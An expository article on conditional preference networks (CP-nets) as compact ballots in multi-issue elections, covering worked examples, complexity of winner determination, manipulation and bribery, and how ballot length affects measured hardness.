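# CP-nets in voting: how a compact encoding of preferences changes the difficulty of finding winners and manipulating elections

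## Voting on many issues at once, and how difficulty is measured

Some elections settle several questions together. A town may vote on both a swimming pool and a tennis court, or a group of friends may have to agree on one starter, one main course and one wine. The winner is a combination of answers, and the number of combinations grows so fast that a voter soon cannot rank them all. Researchers in computer science and social choice theory (the study of methods for collective decisions) have therefore looked for shorter ballots. One of the most studied is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, which replaces a full ranking with a list of statements such as "with fish, I prefer white wine". Computer scientists measure difficulty relative to the length of the input, so a new way of writing preferences down can make an easy election count as a hard one, even though the voters' preferences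 stay the same.

### Issues and candidates

In an example from *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues, 2008), the town has five voters and two issues, the pool and the court, each with two possible values, yes and no. A candidate is a complete choice of values for all the issues, so this election has four candidates: both, pool only, court only, and neither. Voters 1 and 2 rank them in the order pool only, court only, neither, both. Voters 3 and 4 rank them in the order court only, pool only, neither, both. Voter 5 ranks them in the order both, pool only, court only, neither.

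Voter 1 wants the town to build the pool if there will be no court, but not if there will be one. A separate yes/no vote on the pool cannot record that this preference depends on the decision about the court. If the first four voters each vote as if their favourite candidate will win, the town ends up with both facilities, which four of its five voters rank last.

Each added yes/no issue doubles the number of candidates, because every existing combination can be paired with a yes or a no on the new issue. With m issues there are 2^m candidates, so three issues give eight and ten give 1,024. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) lists 14 propositions for the ballot of 3 November 2026, which makes 16,384 possible joint results. Some of these propositions were linked. Proposition 40 proposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of Californians with more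 than a billion dollars, and Propositions 41 and 42 both had provisions that could block it if they drew more yes votes, according to KALW's *Prop 40 has two competing measures* (2026). A supporter of the tax therefore had a reason to oppose the other two regardless of their merits. The tax lost, and Proposition 42 led with 54% in a partial count, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026). Lang and Xia's *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (2016) gives an earlier example from the state's 2012 ballot, where two propositions would both have raised taxes for education in different ways.

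### Rules for choosing among whole candidates

The simplest voting rules score whole candidates in one step. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, describe such rules by a row of points, one number for each position on a ballot. Plurality gives one point to a voter's top candidate and nothing to the rest. Under k-approval, the top k candidates on each ballot get a point apiece. Veto gives a point to everyone except the candidate in last place, so with four candidates it is the same thing as 3-approval. The town's five ballots produce these scores:

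| Candidate | Plurality | 2-approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Court only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Plurality and veto leave a tie between "pool only" and "court only", and 2-approval elects "pool only". Pairwise majority compares two candidates at a time by counting how many voters prefer each. "Pool only" beats "court only" by three votes to two, "both" by four to one, and "neither" by five to none. A candidate that wins every such contest is a Condorcet winner. An election has at most one Condorcet winner and may have none, because majorities can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

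Ballots that rank every candidate become impractical with only a few issues. Endriss (2024), in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*, counts about 1.27 × 10^89 possible rankings for six yes/no issues. Asking each voter only for a favourite is easy, but it can give too little information to pick a winner. With ten issues and twenty voters whose favourites are random, Endriss puts the chance that no candidate receives more than one vote at about 83%, in which case the tie-breaking rule decides the winner.

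### Combinatorial vote

Most voting theory assumed a list of candidates short enough to write out, as in an election for president. Lang (2003) dropped this assumption in *Logical preference representation and combinatorial vote*, which extends a 2002 conference version and is usually cited by its journal date, 2004. In Lang's example, a group chooses a shared menu of four courses with six options for each, which gives 6^4 = 1,296 candidates. If preferences for each course were independent of the others, the group could vote on each course separately. But a voter may want smoked salmon to start if the main course is vegetable curry, and mushroom risotto otherwise.

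In Lang's definition, a combinatorial vote has two steps. Voters state their preferences in a fixed compact language, and a voting rule then automatically picks the winner from those statements. The language might consist of logical formulas, goals with weights or priorities, or conditional statements like those in a CP-net. The difficulty of finding the winner depends on both the language and the rule. Lang thought some rules were unsuitable here because they require counting through an enormous set. One example is the Borda count, which scores a candidate by the number of candidates ranked below it. This objection does not apply to plurality and veto.

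*Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote* (Lang, 2004) describes an obvious way to run such a vote, which is to collect the compact ballots, expand each into the whole preference relation, and apply the rule. This always finds the right winner, but it requires writing out the exponentially long list that the compact ballots had avoided. The interesting question is whether a computer can find the winner from the compact ballots without writing out that list.

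### Winner determination, manipulation and bribery

Winner determination is the task of computing the winner from the ballots. Complexity theorists like problems with a yes or no answer, so they often ask, as Endriss does, whether a given candidate is a winner for a given set of ballots.

Manipulation means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. In the town's plurality election, voter 5's favourite option, "both", has one vote, while "pool only" and "court only" are tied with two each. By ranking "pool only" first, voter 5 can break the tie in favour of their second choice over their third. The computational problem is to decide, given everyone else's ballots and a candidate p, whether the manipulator can cast a ballot that makes p win. Classical theorems show that essentially every voting system can sometimes be manipulated. Bartholdi, Tovey and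 Trick, whose work opened the field, asked for which systems a successful manipulation is hard to compute.

In bribery, an outsider changes other people's ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues, who began its study, define the problem as deciding whether a briber, given the candidates, the ballots, a favoured candidate p and a number k, can make p a winner by changing the ballots of at most k voters. Under plurality, a briber who wanted the town to build nothing would have to bribe two voters, for instance voters 1 and 3, because after one bribe some other candidate still has two votes. In a second version, each voter has a price and k is the budget.

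Hardness is a drawback in winner determination, because somebody has to announce a result, but it is welcome in the other two problems. Lang expected manipulation to be hard when the candidates have a strong combinatorial structure, and thought a proof of this would count in favour of combinatorial vote. However, by the time of *Swap Bribery* (2009), a study of bribes that reorder candidates on a ballot, several researchers had already argued that the standard notion of hardness may be too weak to protect an election. It concerns the worst inputs, and a manipulator may well face an easier one.

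### Running time against input length

Theorists count the steps an algorithm takes on the worst input of a given length L. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the count stays below a fixed power of L, such as L² or L³. An algorithm whose steps grow like 2^L is impractical on all but small inputs.

An algorithm that looks once at each of the 2^m candidates counts as fast when the ballots are explicit rankings, because the input already has at least 2^m entries. If each ballot is a compact description a few times m symbols long, the same algorithm takes exponential time. It does the same work in both cases, but its running time is measured relative to the length of the input. With 40 issues, an explicit ranking has about 1.1 trillion entries, while a compact ballot might fit on a page.

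The list of voters can be compressed in a similar way. Faliszewski and colleagues distinguish formats that list each ballot separately from formats that list identical ballots once, with a count. In the second format, a million identical ballots become one ballot and a 20-digit binary number, so an algorithm that goes through the voters one by one is slow relative to the length of its input.

### The classes

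P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Checking whether a candidate wins under plurality is in P when the rankings are given explicitly.

NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Bribery under plurality with explicit rankings is in NP because the list of bribed voters and their new ballots is such a proof. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every no answer has such a proof. Deciding whether a given candidate is a Condorcet winner is in co-NP whenever it is easy to compute which of two candidates each voter prefers, because a single rival whom the candidate does not beat proves that the answer is no.

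Theorists show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, a polynomial-time translation of every input of problem A into an input of problem B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. For instance, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery under plurality is in P when votes carry different weights, but NP-complete when the weighted voters also have prices.

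Endriss gives a short reduction for Lang's result that, in combinatorial vote, recognising a loser is NP-complete and recognising a winner is co-NP-complete. The reduction starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula φ makes φ true. Each variable becomes a yes/no issue, and one more issue, p, is added. The election has a single voter, whose ballot is the formula "φ and p" and who prefers every candidate that makes this formula true to every candidate that makes it false. The rule, a version of plurality, gives a point to each candidate to which the voter prefers no other. Any candidate with p set to no makes the formula false, so it loses exactly when some other candidate makes the formula true, which is possible exactly when φ is satisfiable.

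With one voter there is nothing to aggregate, so all the difficulty lies in working out what the ballot means. CP-nets make this easier, since Chevaleyre and colleagues note that the voter's best candidate is easy to find as long as the dependencies between issues do not form a cycle. Lang found the same kind of gap between encodings for pairwise majority. A computer can determine in quadratic time whether a Condorcet winner exists from explicit rankings, but when each ballot is a logical formula, even confirming that a given candidate is the Condorcet winner is co-NP-complete.

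Some problems in voting with CP-nets are harder still, and the polynomial hierarchy classifies them by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. NP problems have a single "there is" and co-NP problems a single "for all". At the second level, Σ₂ᵖ problems have the form "there is … such that for all …", and Π₂ᵖ problems the form "for all … there is …". *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) shows that deciding whether there is a candidate that no rival beats by a majority is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether a given candidate beats every rival by a majority is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP, where the problem falls when candidates are easy to compare. It is harder here because it can be hard to tell from a CP-net which of two candidates the voter prefers, so for every rival there must be evidence that a majority prefers the given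 candidate.

The third level adds one more alternation. For example, "Can k bribes make p beat every rival by a majority?" has the Σ₃ᵖ form when comparisons need evidence, because the answer is yes if there is a set of k bribes such that, for every rival, there is a proof that a majority prefers p to that rival.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Lang's example is deciding whether a voter prefers one candidate to another when the ballot consists of general "all else being equal" statements. The voter has this preference if a chain of such statements links the two candidates. The chain may pass through exponentially many candidates, but searching for it takes only polynomial memory. This decision problem is PSPACE-complete.

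P lies inside NP and co-NP, these lie inside both second-level classes, the second level lies inside the third, and PSPACE contains them all. Lang reports that complexity theorists strongly believe the classes get larger at each step. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem on every input, or a problem complete for any of the higher classes.

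## What a CP-net says about a voter's ranking

To fill in a CP-net, a voter takes each issue in turn, names the other issues that affect their preference on it, and states that preference for every combination of values those other issues can take. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) gave the standard definition in *CP-nets*. They had in mind shopping sites and similar software, whose users rarely have the patience to rank every product. Voting researchers adopted the format for ballots.

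### Graph, domains and tables

Let the issues be X₁ to Xₘ, each with a domain, the finite set of values it can take. A CP-net consists of a directed graph with a point for each issue, and a table for each issue. An arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y and means that the voter's preference over the values of Y may depend on the value of X. An issue's table has one row for each combination of its parents' values, so an issue without parents has just one row. Each row ranks the issue's values. For a yes/no issue, a row is a single cp-statement, which Dorn and Krüger (2014), in *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets*, write as a: b > b̄, meaning "given a, the voter prefers b to b̄". A CP-net is acyclic if no path of arrows leads from an issue back to itself.

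Once the values of X's parents are fixed, the voter's preference on X must not depend on the remaining issues. Decision theorists call this conditional preferential independence. As Lang and Xia (2009) point out in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, it can hold in only one direction. For example, a voter's choice of wine may depend on the food even though their choice of food does not depend on the wine.

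Every cp-statement carries the condition "all else equal". Boutilier and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant that a round table beats a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table beats any square one. Formally, a ranking satisfies the statement u: x > x′ if it places the candidate (u, x, y) above (u, x′, y) for every choice y of values for the issues other than X and its parents. A ranking satisfies the CP-net if it satisfies every row of every table.

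### A dinner with three issues

In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, the issues are a main course, a soup and a wine. The voter does not want fish twice in one dinner, and wants the wine to suit the soup:

- Main course: meat > fish.
- Soup: with a meat main, fish soup > vegetable soup; with a fish main, vegetable soup > fish soup.
- Wine: with fish soup, white > red; with vegetable soup, red > white.

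The graph is a chain, with one arrow from main course to soup and another from soup to wine. The preference for meat holds for each of the four pairings of soup and wine, so it settles four comparisons between candidates. Each of the four statements about soup or wine settles two. Together, the five statements settle 12 comparisons, one for every pair of candidates that differ in exactly one issue.

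An improving flip changes one issue to the value the voter prefers under the statement that applies. In the graph of all eight candidates, each of the 12 comparisons is an arrow from the worse candidate to the better one. The table lists the arrows by the issue that changes.

| Candidate | Main course | Soup | Wine | Improving flips lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | fish | white | none |
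| 2 | meat | fish | red | 1 (wine) |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red | 2 (soup) |
| 4 | meat | vegetable | white | 1 (soup), 3 (wine) |
| 5 | fish | vegetable | red | 3 (main course) |
| 6 | fish | vegetable | white | 4 (main course), 5 (wine) |
| 7 | fish | fish | white | 1 (main course), 6 (soup) |
| 8 | fish | fish | red | 2 (main course), 5 (soup), 7 (wine) |

Most pairs of candidates differ in more than one issue, and the voter's preference between them has to follow from a chain of flips. For instance, no single statement compares candidate 5 with candidate 2, but an improving flip of the main course leads from 5 to 3, and an improving flip of the soup leads from 3 to 2, so candidate 2 dominates candidate 5. As the number of issues grows, a smaller share of pairs differ in a single issue. With ten yes/no issues, only 5,120 of the 523,776 pairs do, about 1%.

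Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic CP-net one candidate dominates another exactly when every ranking that satisfies the net places the first higher. If a chain of flips leads from candidate o to candidate o′, every such ranking agrees with each flip and therefore places o′ above o. If no chain leads from o to o′, some ranking agrees with all the arrows and places o above o′, and any ranking that agrees with all the arrows satisfies the net. Finding a chain can be slow in a large net, but finding the voter's favourite is easy.

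### The best candidate

To find the favourite, a program goes through the issues in dependency order, parents before children, and gives each one the value the voter prefers given the values already chosen. Boutilier and colleagues call this a forward sweep. In the dinner example, it picks meat, then fish soup because the main course is meat, then white wine because the soup is fish. The sweep takes one table lookup per issue, so a ballot on 40 issues needs 40 lookups.

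The same sweep proves that this candidate beats all others. It starts from any other candidate and goes through the issues in order, changing each value, where necessary, to the one the voter prefers given the parents' values. Every change is an improving flip. The sweep always ends at the same candidate because an issue's new value depends only on issues that come before it. A chain of at most m flips therefore leads from every candidate to this one. From the fish main, fish soup and red wine, two flips suffice, first to meat and then to white wine. Reversing every statement and sweeping again gives the single worst candidate, which here is that same meal.

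The method still works when some values are outside the voter's control. If the kitchen has no meat, the program fixes the main course as fish, and the sweep returns vegetable soup and red wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a document viewer that used the method this way. A physician's CP-net recorded how the parts of a medical record should appear together, such as notes in summary form beside certain images. Whenever a reader opened or hid an image, the program held that choice fixed and swept through the rest.

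An acyclic CP-net also always has at least one ranking that satisfies it. You can build such a ranking by taking an issue without parents, placing all candidates with its preferred value above the others, and repeating this within each group for the remaining issues. For the dinner, this gives the order 1 to 8 in the table.

### Incomparable candidates

The only other ranking that satisfies the dinner net swaps candidates 4 and 5. Candidate 4 has the preferred main course, but its soup and wine both go against the voter's statements. Candidate 5 goes against only the statement about the main course. No chain of flips leads from either candidate to the other, so they are incomparable.

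A chain of dependencies leaves only one of the 28 pairs open because "all else equal" gives parents priority over their children. Take a smaller dinner with only soup and wine, where the voter prefers fish soup and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Fish soup with red wine has the wrong wine, and vegetable soup with red wine has the wrong soup. Both have the same wine, so the voter's preference for fish soup ranks the first higher. A wrong soup is therefore worse than a wrong wine, even though the voter never said which matters more. Only one ranking of the four candidates satisfies this net. However, priority does not always settle whether one fault in a parent is worse than two faults further down, as candidates 4 and 5 show.

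If the voter's preference on each issue does not depend on the other issues, there is no such priority, and far more pairs of candidates are incomparable. One candidate then dominates another only if it is at least as good on every issue. With three issues, 9 of the 28 pairs are incomparable. With ten issues, about 89% are.

Boutilier and colleagues' example of evening dress falls in between. The voter prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. They prefer a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt otherwise. Four pairs of outfits are incomparable, and each pairs an outfit with a black jacket and white trousers with one that has a white jacket and black trousers. The jacket and the trousers are both parents of the shirt, but neither is a parent of the other, so the net does not rank either garment above the other.

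### Incomparability is not indifference

When two candidates are incomparable, the ballot does not contain enough information to order them. Some rankings that satisfy the net favour one candidate and some favour the other, though the voter may still have a firm opinion. Indifference is different, because an indifferent voter regards the two as equally good. A voting rule that treats every incomparable pair as a tie would therefore attribute to the voter opinions they never expressed.

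Indifference and a blank row also affect flips differently. If a voter is indifferent between red and white wine given fish soup, a chain can change the wine in either direction while the soup is fish. If the voter leaves that row of the table blank, a chain cannot change the wine while the soup is fish. In the smaller dinner, both versions leave two undominated candidates, fish soup with white wine and fish soup with red. Leaving every table blank would make all 2^m candidates undominated.

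Indifference can make even an acyclic CP-net contradictory. Suppose a voter is indifferent between meat and fish, all else equal, but wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Then meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white, which is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. This chain returns to its start, so no ranking satisfies the statements. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that a voter with these tastes is not indifferent, all else equal, between meat and fish. Indifference between two values of an issue causes no such contradiction if the preferences on the issue's children are the same for both values. For simplicity, most of their results assume that voters have a strict preference in every row.

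### Which rankings fit an acyclic CP-net

With two yes/no issues, we can check all 24 rankings of the four candidates. The key feature of each ranking is the position of the favourite's opposite, the candidate that differs from the favourite on both issues.

If the opposite comes last, the voter's preference on each issue is the same whatever the choice on the other, and a CP-net without arrows fits. If it comes third, exactly one issue depends on the other. The smaller dinner is an example, because its favourite is fish soup with white wine, and vegetable soup with red wine comes third. If the opposite comes second, it beats both of the candidates that differ from it in one issue. The favourite and its opposite are then both local optima, meaning that no single flip improves them. An acyclic CP-net has only one local optimum, so no acyclic CP-net fits. Each of the three cases covers 8 rankings,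 since there are four possible favourites and two ways to order the remaining pair.

The same total comes from counting nets. With two issues, there are 16 ways to fill in the tables:

| Dependencies | Nets | Rankings that satisfy each net | Rankings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| One issue depends on the other | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Each depends on the other, with two local optima | 2 | 4 | 8 |
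| Each depends on the other, with flips that go round in a circle | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Acyclic CP-nets cover 16 of the 24 rankings. The other 8 belong to voters who mainly want the two issues to match or mainly want them to differ.

Such voters are easy to find. In the town with the pool and the court, four of the five voters want exactly one facility. Lang and Xia, who use the same example, note that these four would feel uneasy if asked about the pool or the court separately.

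A cyclic CP-net can record the voters' wish for exactly one facility, but not which facility each voter prefers. Voters 1 and 2 prefer the pool and voters 3 and 4 prefer the court, yet all four would submit the same net, in which each facility is preferred only if the other is not built. Some cyclic nets are not satisfied by any ranking. For example, if a voter wants the wine to match the food but also wants the food not to match the wine, every candidate has an improving flip, so none can be ranked first. Another remedy is to merge the pool and the court into a single issue with four values, which restores an acyclic graph but makes the tables longer.

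The share of rankings that fit an acyclic net shrinks quickly as issues are added. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, prove that with m yes/no issues it is at most m!/2^(2^(m−2)). This bound is 1 or more for two, three or four issues, so it rules nothing out there, but it is about 1.1% for six issues and less than one in 10^70 for ten. The proof fixes an order of the issues and constructs a large family of ways to reshuffle the candidates. Two different rankings that fit the order never produce the same ranking after reshuffling, so each fitting ranking corresponds to a large set of rankings that it shares with no other fitting ranking. The fitting rankings can therefore only be a small share of the total. If cyclic nets are allowed, every ranking satisfies some CP-net, because one can make each issue depend on all the others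 and read the rows off the ranking.

This bound gives equal weight to every possible ranking, including ones nobody would hold, so it does not measure how many real voters an acyclic ballot would exclude. Boutilier and colleagues thought the number would be small. In most domains they found it hard to think of reasonable cyclic nets, because a cycle implies that its issues are equally important. They allowed exceptions such as web page layout, where the best form for each part depends on its neighbours. Two public facilities that serve the same purpose seem to be another, fairly ordinary exception.

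### Which issue matters more

The town's fifth voter wants both facilities, and prefers only the pool to only the court. An acyclic CP-net with two unconditional statements, one for the pool and one for the court, fits this ranking. But the same net fits a voter who would put "court only" second. Distinguishing the two voters would require recording which facility matters more to each, and no cp-statement can do that for two issues that do not depend on each other.

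The outcome of the town's election depends on this missing information. "Pool only" was the Condorcet winner because it beat "court only" by three votes to two. If all five voters submit CP-nets, the two candidates are incomparable on every ballot, so neither gets a vote in that contest.

*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) extends CP-nets to show which issues matter more to a voter. Its tradeoffs-enhanced CP-nets (TCP-nets) add a second type of arrow, which runs from X to Y if the voter would rather have the better value of X than the better value of Y, whatever the values of the other issues. A third type of link makes importance conditional. For example, a traveller may care more about the length of a flight than about the airline, but only if they have to give a talk the next day. One importance arrow from the pool to the court is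 enough to determine the fifth voter's whole ranking.

With more issues, some pairs of outcomes can remain unranked even then. If a voter states that the first issue matters more than the second, and the second more than the third, we still don't know whether they would rather get only the first issue right or both of the others. Brafman and colleagues considered statements about three or more issues at once, but left them out because they thought people would find them unnatural and because they would make computation harder.

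Lexicographic preference trees avoid the incomparable pairs that a CP-net can leave. They assume that the most important issue on which two candidates differ always decides between them, so every tree gives a complete ranking. The order of importance can vary from branch to branch. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, by Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, introduced these trees. Its example is a computer buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. For laptops, the buyer cares next about colour and prefers yellow to black. For desktops, the type of disc drive comes next, and the buyer prefers black to yellow.

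Lexicographic trees give complete rankings, but they can't represent every ranking. For example, no tree can represent the dinner ranking that places candidate 5 above candidate 4, because in that ranking two faults on less important issues outweigh one on the most important issue. With two issues, the trees produce the same 16 rankings as acyclic CP-nets, so they can represent the fifth voter's full ranking but not those of the other four. Lang, Mengin and Xia study the trees as ballots in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*. They note that if the order of importance is the same on every branch, the tree's tables form a CP-net and the whole tree is a TCP-net. If the order varies, the tables need not form a CP-net, and the tree need not be a TCP-net.

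## How cp-statements set the length of the input

The length of a CP-net is the total length of its tables. Each table has one row for each combination of the parents' values, so an issue with k yes/no parents needs 2^k cp-statements. The dinner net, with a main course, a soup and a wine, has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 statements. The evening-dress net, where the shirt depends on both the jacket and the trousers, has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

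### Counting the statements

Every issue has at least one statement, so a net on m issues has at least m statements. If n voters each submit a net, the collection of nets, called a profile, has at least n × m statements. Neither n nor m can therefore be exponential in the length of the input, and one of Dorn and Krüger's bribery algorithms relies on this. The bound applies when the input lists each voter's net separately, rather than listing identical nets once with a count.

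The in-degree sets the upper bound. If no issue has more than k parents, no table has more than 2^k rows, and the net has at most 2^k × m statements. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, give the exact maximum for acyclic nets. Put the issues in dependency order. The first can have no parents, the second at most one, the third at most two, and so on until the limit k takes effect. The longest net therefore has one issue with each number of parents from 0 to k − 1, and m − k issues with k parents. The first group contributes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 statements, so the maximum is (m − k) × 2^k + 2^k − 1. For 20 issues this gives:

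| Most parents per issue | Most cp-statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 143 |
| 5 | 511 |
| 10 | 11,263 |
| 19 (no limit) | 1,048,575 |

In the last row, every issue depends on all the earlier ones, so there are 2^20 − 1 statements, one fewer than the number of candidates.

Issues with more than two values need longer tables. If every issue has d values, an issue with k parents needs d^k rows, and each row ranks d values. Twenty three-valued issues with at most two parents each need up to 166 rows. Alanazi and colleagues count rows, but they note that counting d − 1 pairwise preferences per row might be fairer, which would give 332 here. The choice of measure matters if a town merges issues to get rid of a cycle, as it could with the pool and the court. Merging all m two-valued issues would leave one issue with 2^m values, and the CP-net would have a single row that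 explicitly ranks all the candidates.

### Compact nets

Dorn and Krüger call a CP-net compact if a constant bounds the number of parents of each issue. Any single net meets some such bound, since an issue among 20 can have at most 19 parents. The definition is therefore meaningful only for a family of elections, where the same limit must hold for any number of issues. With a limit of two parents, each voter has between one and four statements per issue, so a profile with n voters and m issues has between n × m and 4 × n × m statements. An algorithm is then polynomial in n and m exactly when it is polynomial in the length of the input.

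Boutilier and colleagues made the same assumption when they analysed how hard it is to compare two candidates, because the tables are part of the problem's description and grow exponentially with the number of parents. Another reason is practical, since somebody has to fill in the tables. A determined voter could answer seventy-five questions, though the ballot would be long.

A constant limit on the number of parents is stricter than necessary if the only aim is to keep ballots short. If each issue could have up to log₂ m parents, its table would have at most m rows and the net at most m² statements, which is still polynomial in m. A limit proportional to m is too loose. With up to m/2 parents per issue, for example, the maximum grows from 11,263 statements for 20 issues to about 22 million for 40.

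### Ballots measured in bits

We can compare CP-nets with explicit rankings by counting the bits each one takes. With 20 yes/no issues there are 1,048,576 candidates, so a voter who lists them in order at 20 bits each needs about 21 million bits. Giving each of the (2^20)! possible rankings its own code takes slightly fewer bits, log₂((2^20)!), which is about 19.5 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes.

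A cp-statement about a yes/no issue takes one bit, because it records only which of two values the voter prefers. The net must also record each issue's parents. In a net on 20 issues with at most two parents each, an issue has 191 possible sets of parents: the empty set, any one of the 19 other issues, or any of their 171 pairs. Eight bits are enough to pick one. The whole net takes at most 20 × 8 = 160 bits for the parents and 75 bits for the cp-statements, or 235 bits in total, which is about 83,000 times shorter than the ranking.

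The input is short because each statement holds "all else equal", so a single bit settles many comparisons. With 20 issues, a statement about an issue without parents settles 524,288 comparisons, and one about an issue with two parents settles 131,072. Together, the 75 statements directly settle 10,485,760 of the roughly 550 billion pairs of candidates.

Without a limit on the number of parents, the tables can take 1,048,575 bits, and the order of the issues takes another 62. This is about 19 times shorter than an explicit ranking, but both lengths roughly double with each added issue.

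Better notation could not shorten the tables in the worst cases. The longest net with at most two parents per issue has 75 rows, and we can choose one pair of candidates that each row compares. A voter can fill in each row either way, so the answers on these 75 pairs can form any of 2^75 patterns. A notation that distinguishes all these voters therefore needs at least 75 bits for some of them. Alanazi and colleagues prove this as a lower bound on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure from learning theory of how many yes/no answers a class of models can combine freely. For acyclic nets without a limit on parents, they show that the dimension is exactly 2^m − 1.

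### Why short ballots cover few rankings

A string of 235 bits can take at most 2^235 forms. There are about 2^19,458,756 rankings of the candidates. If each net of this length represented a single ranking, the nets would cover at most about one in 2^19,458,521 of the rankings.

This counting argument applies to every ballot format, because there are fewer short codes than long ones and each code can stand for only one ranking. With 20 issues, fewer than one ranking in 500 can have a code at least ten bits shorter than 19.5 million bits. A format can therefore give short codes to only a small share of rankings, and CP-nets give them to rankings in which each issue depends on few others.

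A CP-net usually stands for more than one ranking, though, because it leaves some pairs open. There are two ways to handle this, and one is to complete each net into a single ranking, as any rule that needs full rankings must do. The usual method adds an order of importance over the issues, with parents before children, and ranks the candidates as a lexicographic preference tree would. There are m! orders of importance, and for each there are 2^(2^m − 1) ways to fill in the tables if every issue may depend on all the more important ones. Each combination gives a different ranking. With two issues, this gives the 16 rankings that fit an acyclic net. With three issues, it gives 768 of the 40,320 possible rankings, or 1.9%. With 20 issues, it gives about 2^(1 million) of the roughly 2^(19.5 million) possible rankings.

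The other way is to ask how many rankings satisfy at least one acyclic net. For 20 issues, the bound from Xia and colleagues puts this at less than one ranking in 10^78,000, however long the tables are. Counting codes does not bound this number, because a single net may fit an enormous number of rankings.

### Inflated hardness and hidden hardness

Looking up every candidate once on every ballot takes time linear in the length of the input if the ballots are explicit rankings, but exponential in that length if they are compact CP-nets. The table gives the lengths for one voter.

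| Issues | Candidates to look up | Bits in an explicit ranking | Most statements, two parents per issue | Most statements, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8,769 | 35 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 19.5 million | 75 | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 30.7 billion | 115 | 1.07 billion |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 42.4 trillion | 155 | 1.10 trillion |

Going from 20 issues to 40 roughly doubles the length of the compact ballot and multiplies the number of steps by about a million. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the ballot's length. A problem has inflated hardness if an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of explicit rankings, but it is hard when the input length is that of CP-nets. The candidates, voters and preferences can be the same in both versions.

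The table shows that one method is slow on compact ballots. This does not prove that any problem has inflated hardness, because another method may avoid the scan. For example, a program can find a voter's favourite candidate with 20 table lookups instead of going through a million candidates. To establish inflated hardness, a researcher needs a reduction from a known hard problem that produces short CP-nets.

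Suppose 100 voters submit nets of 75 statements each, and one more voter submits a net with 19 unconditional issues and a twentieth that depends on all of them. The first 100 ballots contain 7,500 statements, and the last contains 524,307. Looking up every candidate on all 101 ballots takes about 106 million steps, far less than the square of the input's length, which is about 283 billion. For any number of issues m, a single table with m − 1 parents has 2^(m−1) rows, so there are only about twice as many candidates as statements in the input. The scan therefore counts as polynomial, even though the other 100 ballots take exactly as much work as before.

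Hidden hardness is difficulty that a problem's complexity classification does not show. It can come from long inputs, ballot formats that cannot express the hard cases, or definitions that replace the original question with an easier one.

Allowing long tables does not by itself make a hard problem easy. Complexity theorists judge a problem by its worst inputs of each length, and compact nets are still permitted, so a problem that is NP-hard for compact nets stays NP-hard when voters may also submit long ones. Long tables can make a problem count as easier only when all the hard cases need them. The input is then so long that a search exponential in the number of issues can run in time polynomial in the input's length.

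Some tables are longer than necessary because they include parents that don't affect the preference. A voter who always wants the pool could name ten irrelevant issues as its parents and fill in 1,024 rows with the same preference. Alanazi and colleagues exclude such dummy parents from their nets. A program can also remove them in polynomial time by checking, for each parent, whether the preference ever changes when only that parent's value does. This does not shorten a table in which every parent affects the preference.

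### Formulas and default rows

Even when a variable's preferences really depend on many parents, they can follow a simple rule that takes few rows to write. Boutilier and colleagues' net for displaying a medical record has six parts, with up to six display options each. A full table for the physician's notes would need 12 rows, one for each combination of a scan's six options and a graph's two. They used three rows, one for when the scan is hidden, one for when the scan is visible and the graph is shown, and one for all other cases. The whole net has 13 rows instead of the 42 that full tables would need.

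In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) use generalised CP-nets, where the condition of a statement can be any logical formula about the other issues. They measure a net by the total length of its formulas. They point out that such a net can be exponentially shorter than the equivalent tables, so researchers must specify how the input is written when they state a problem.

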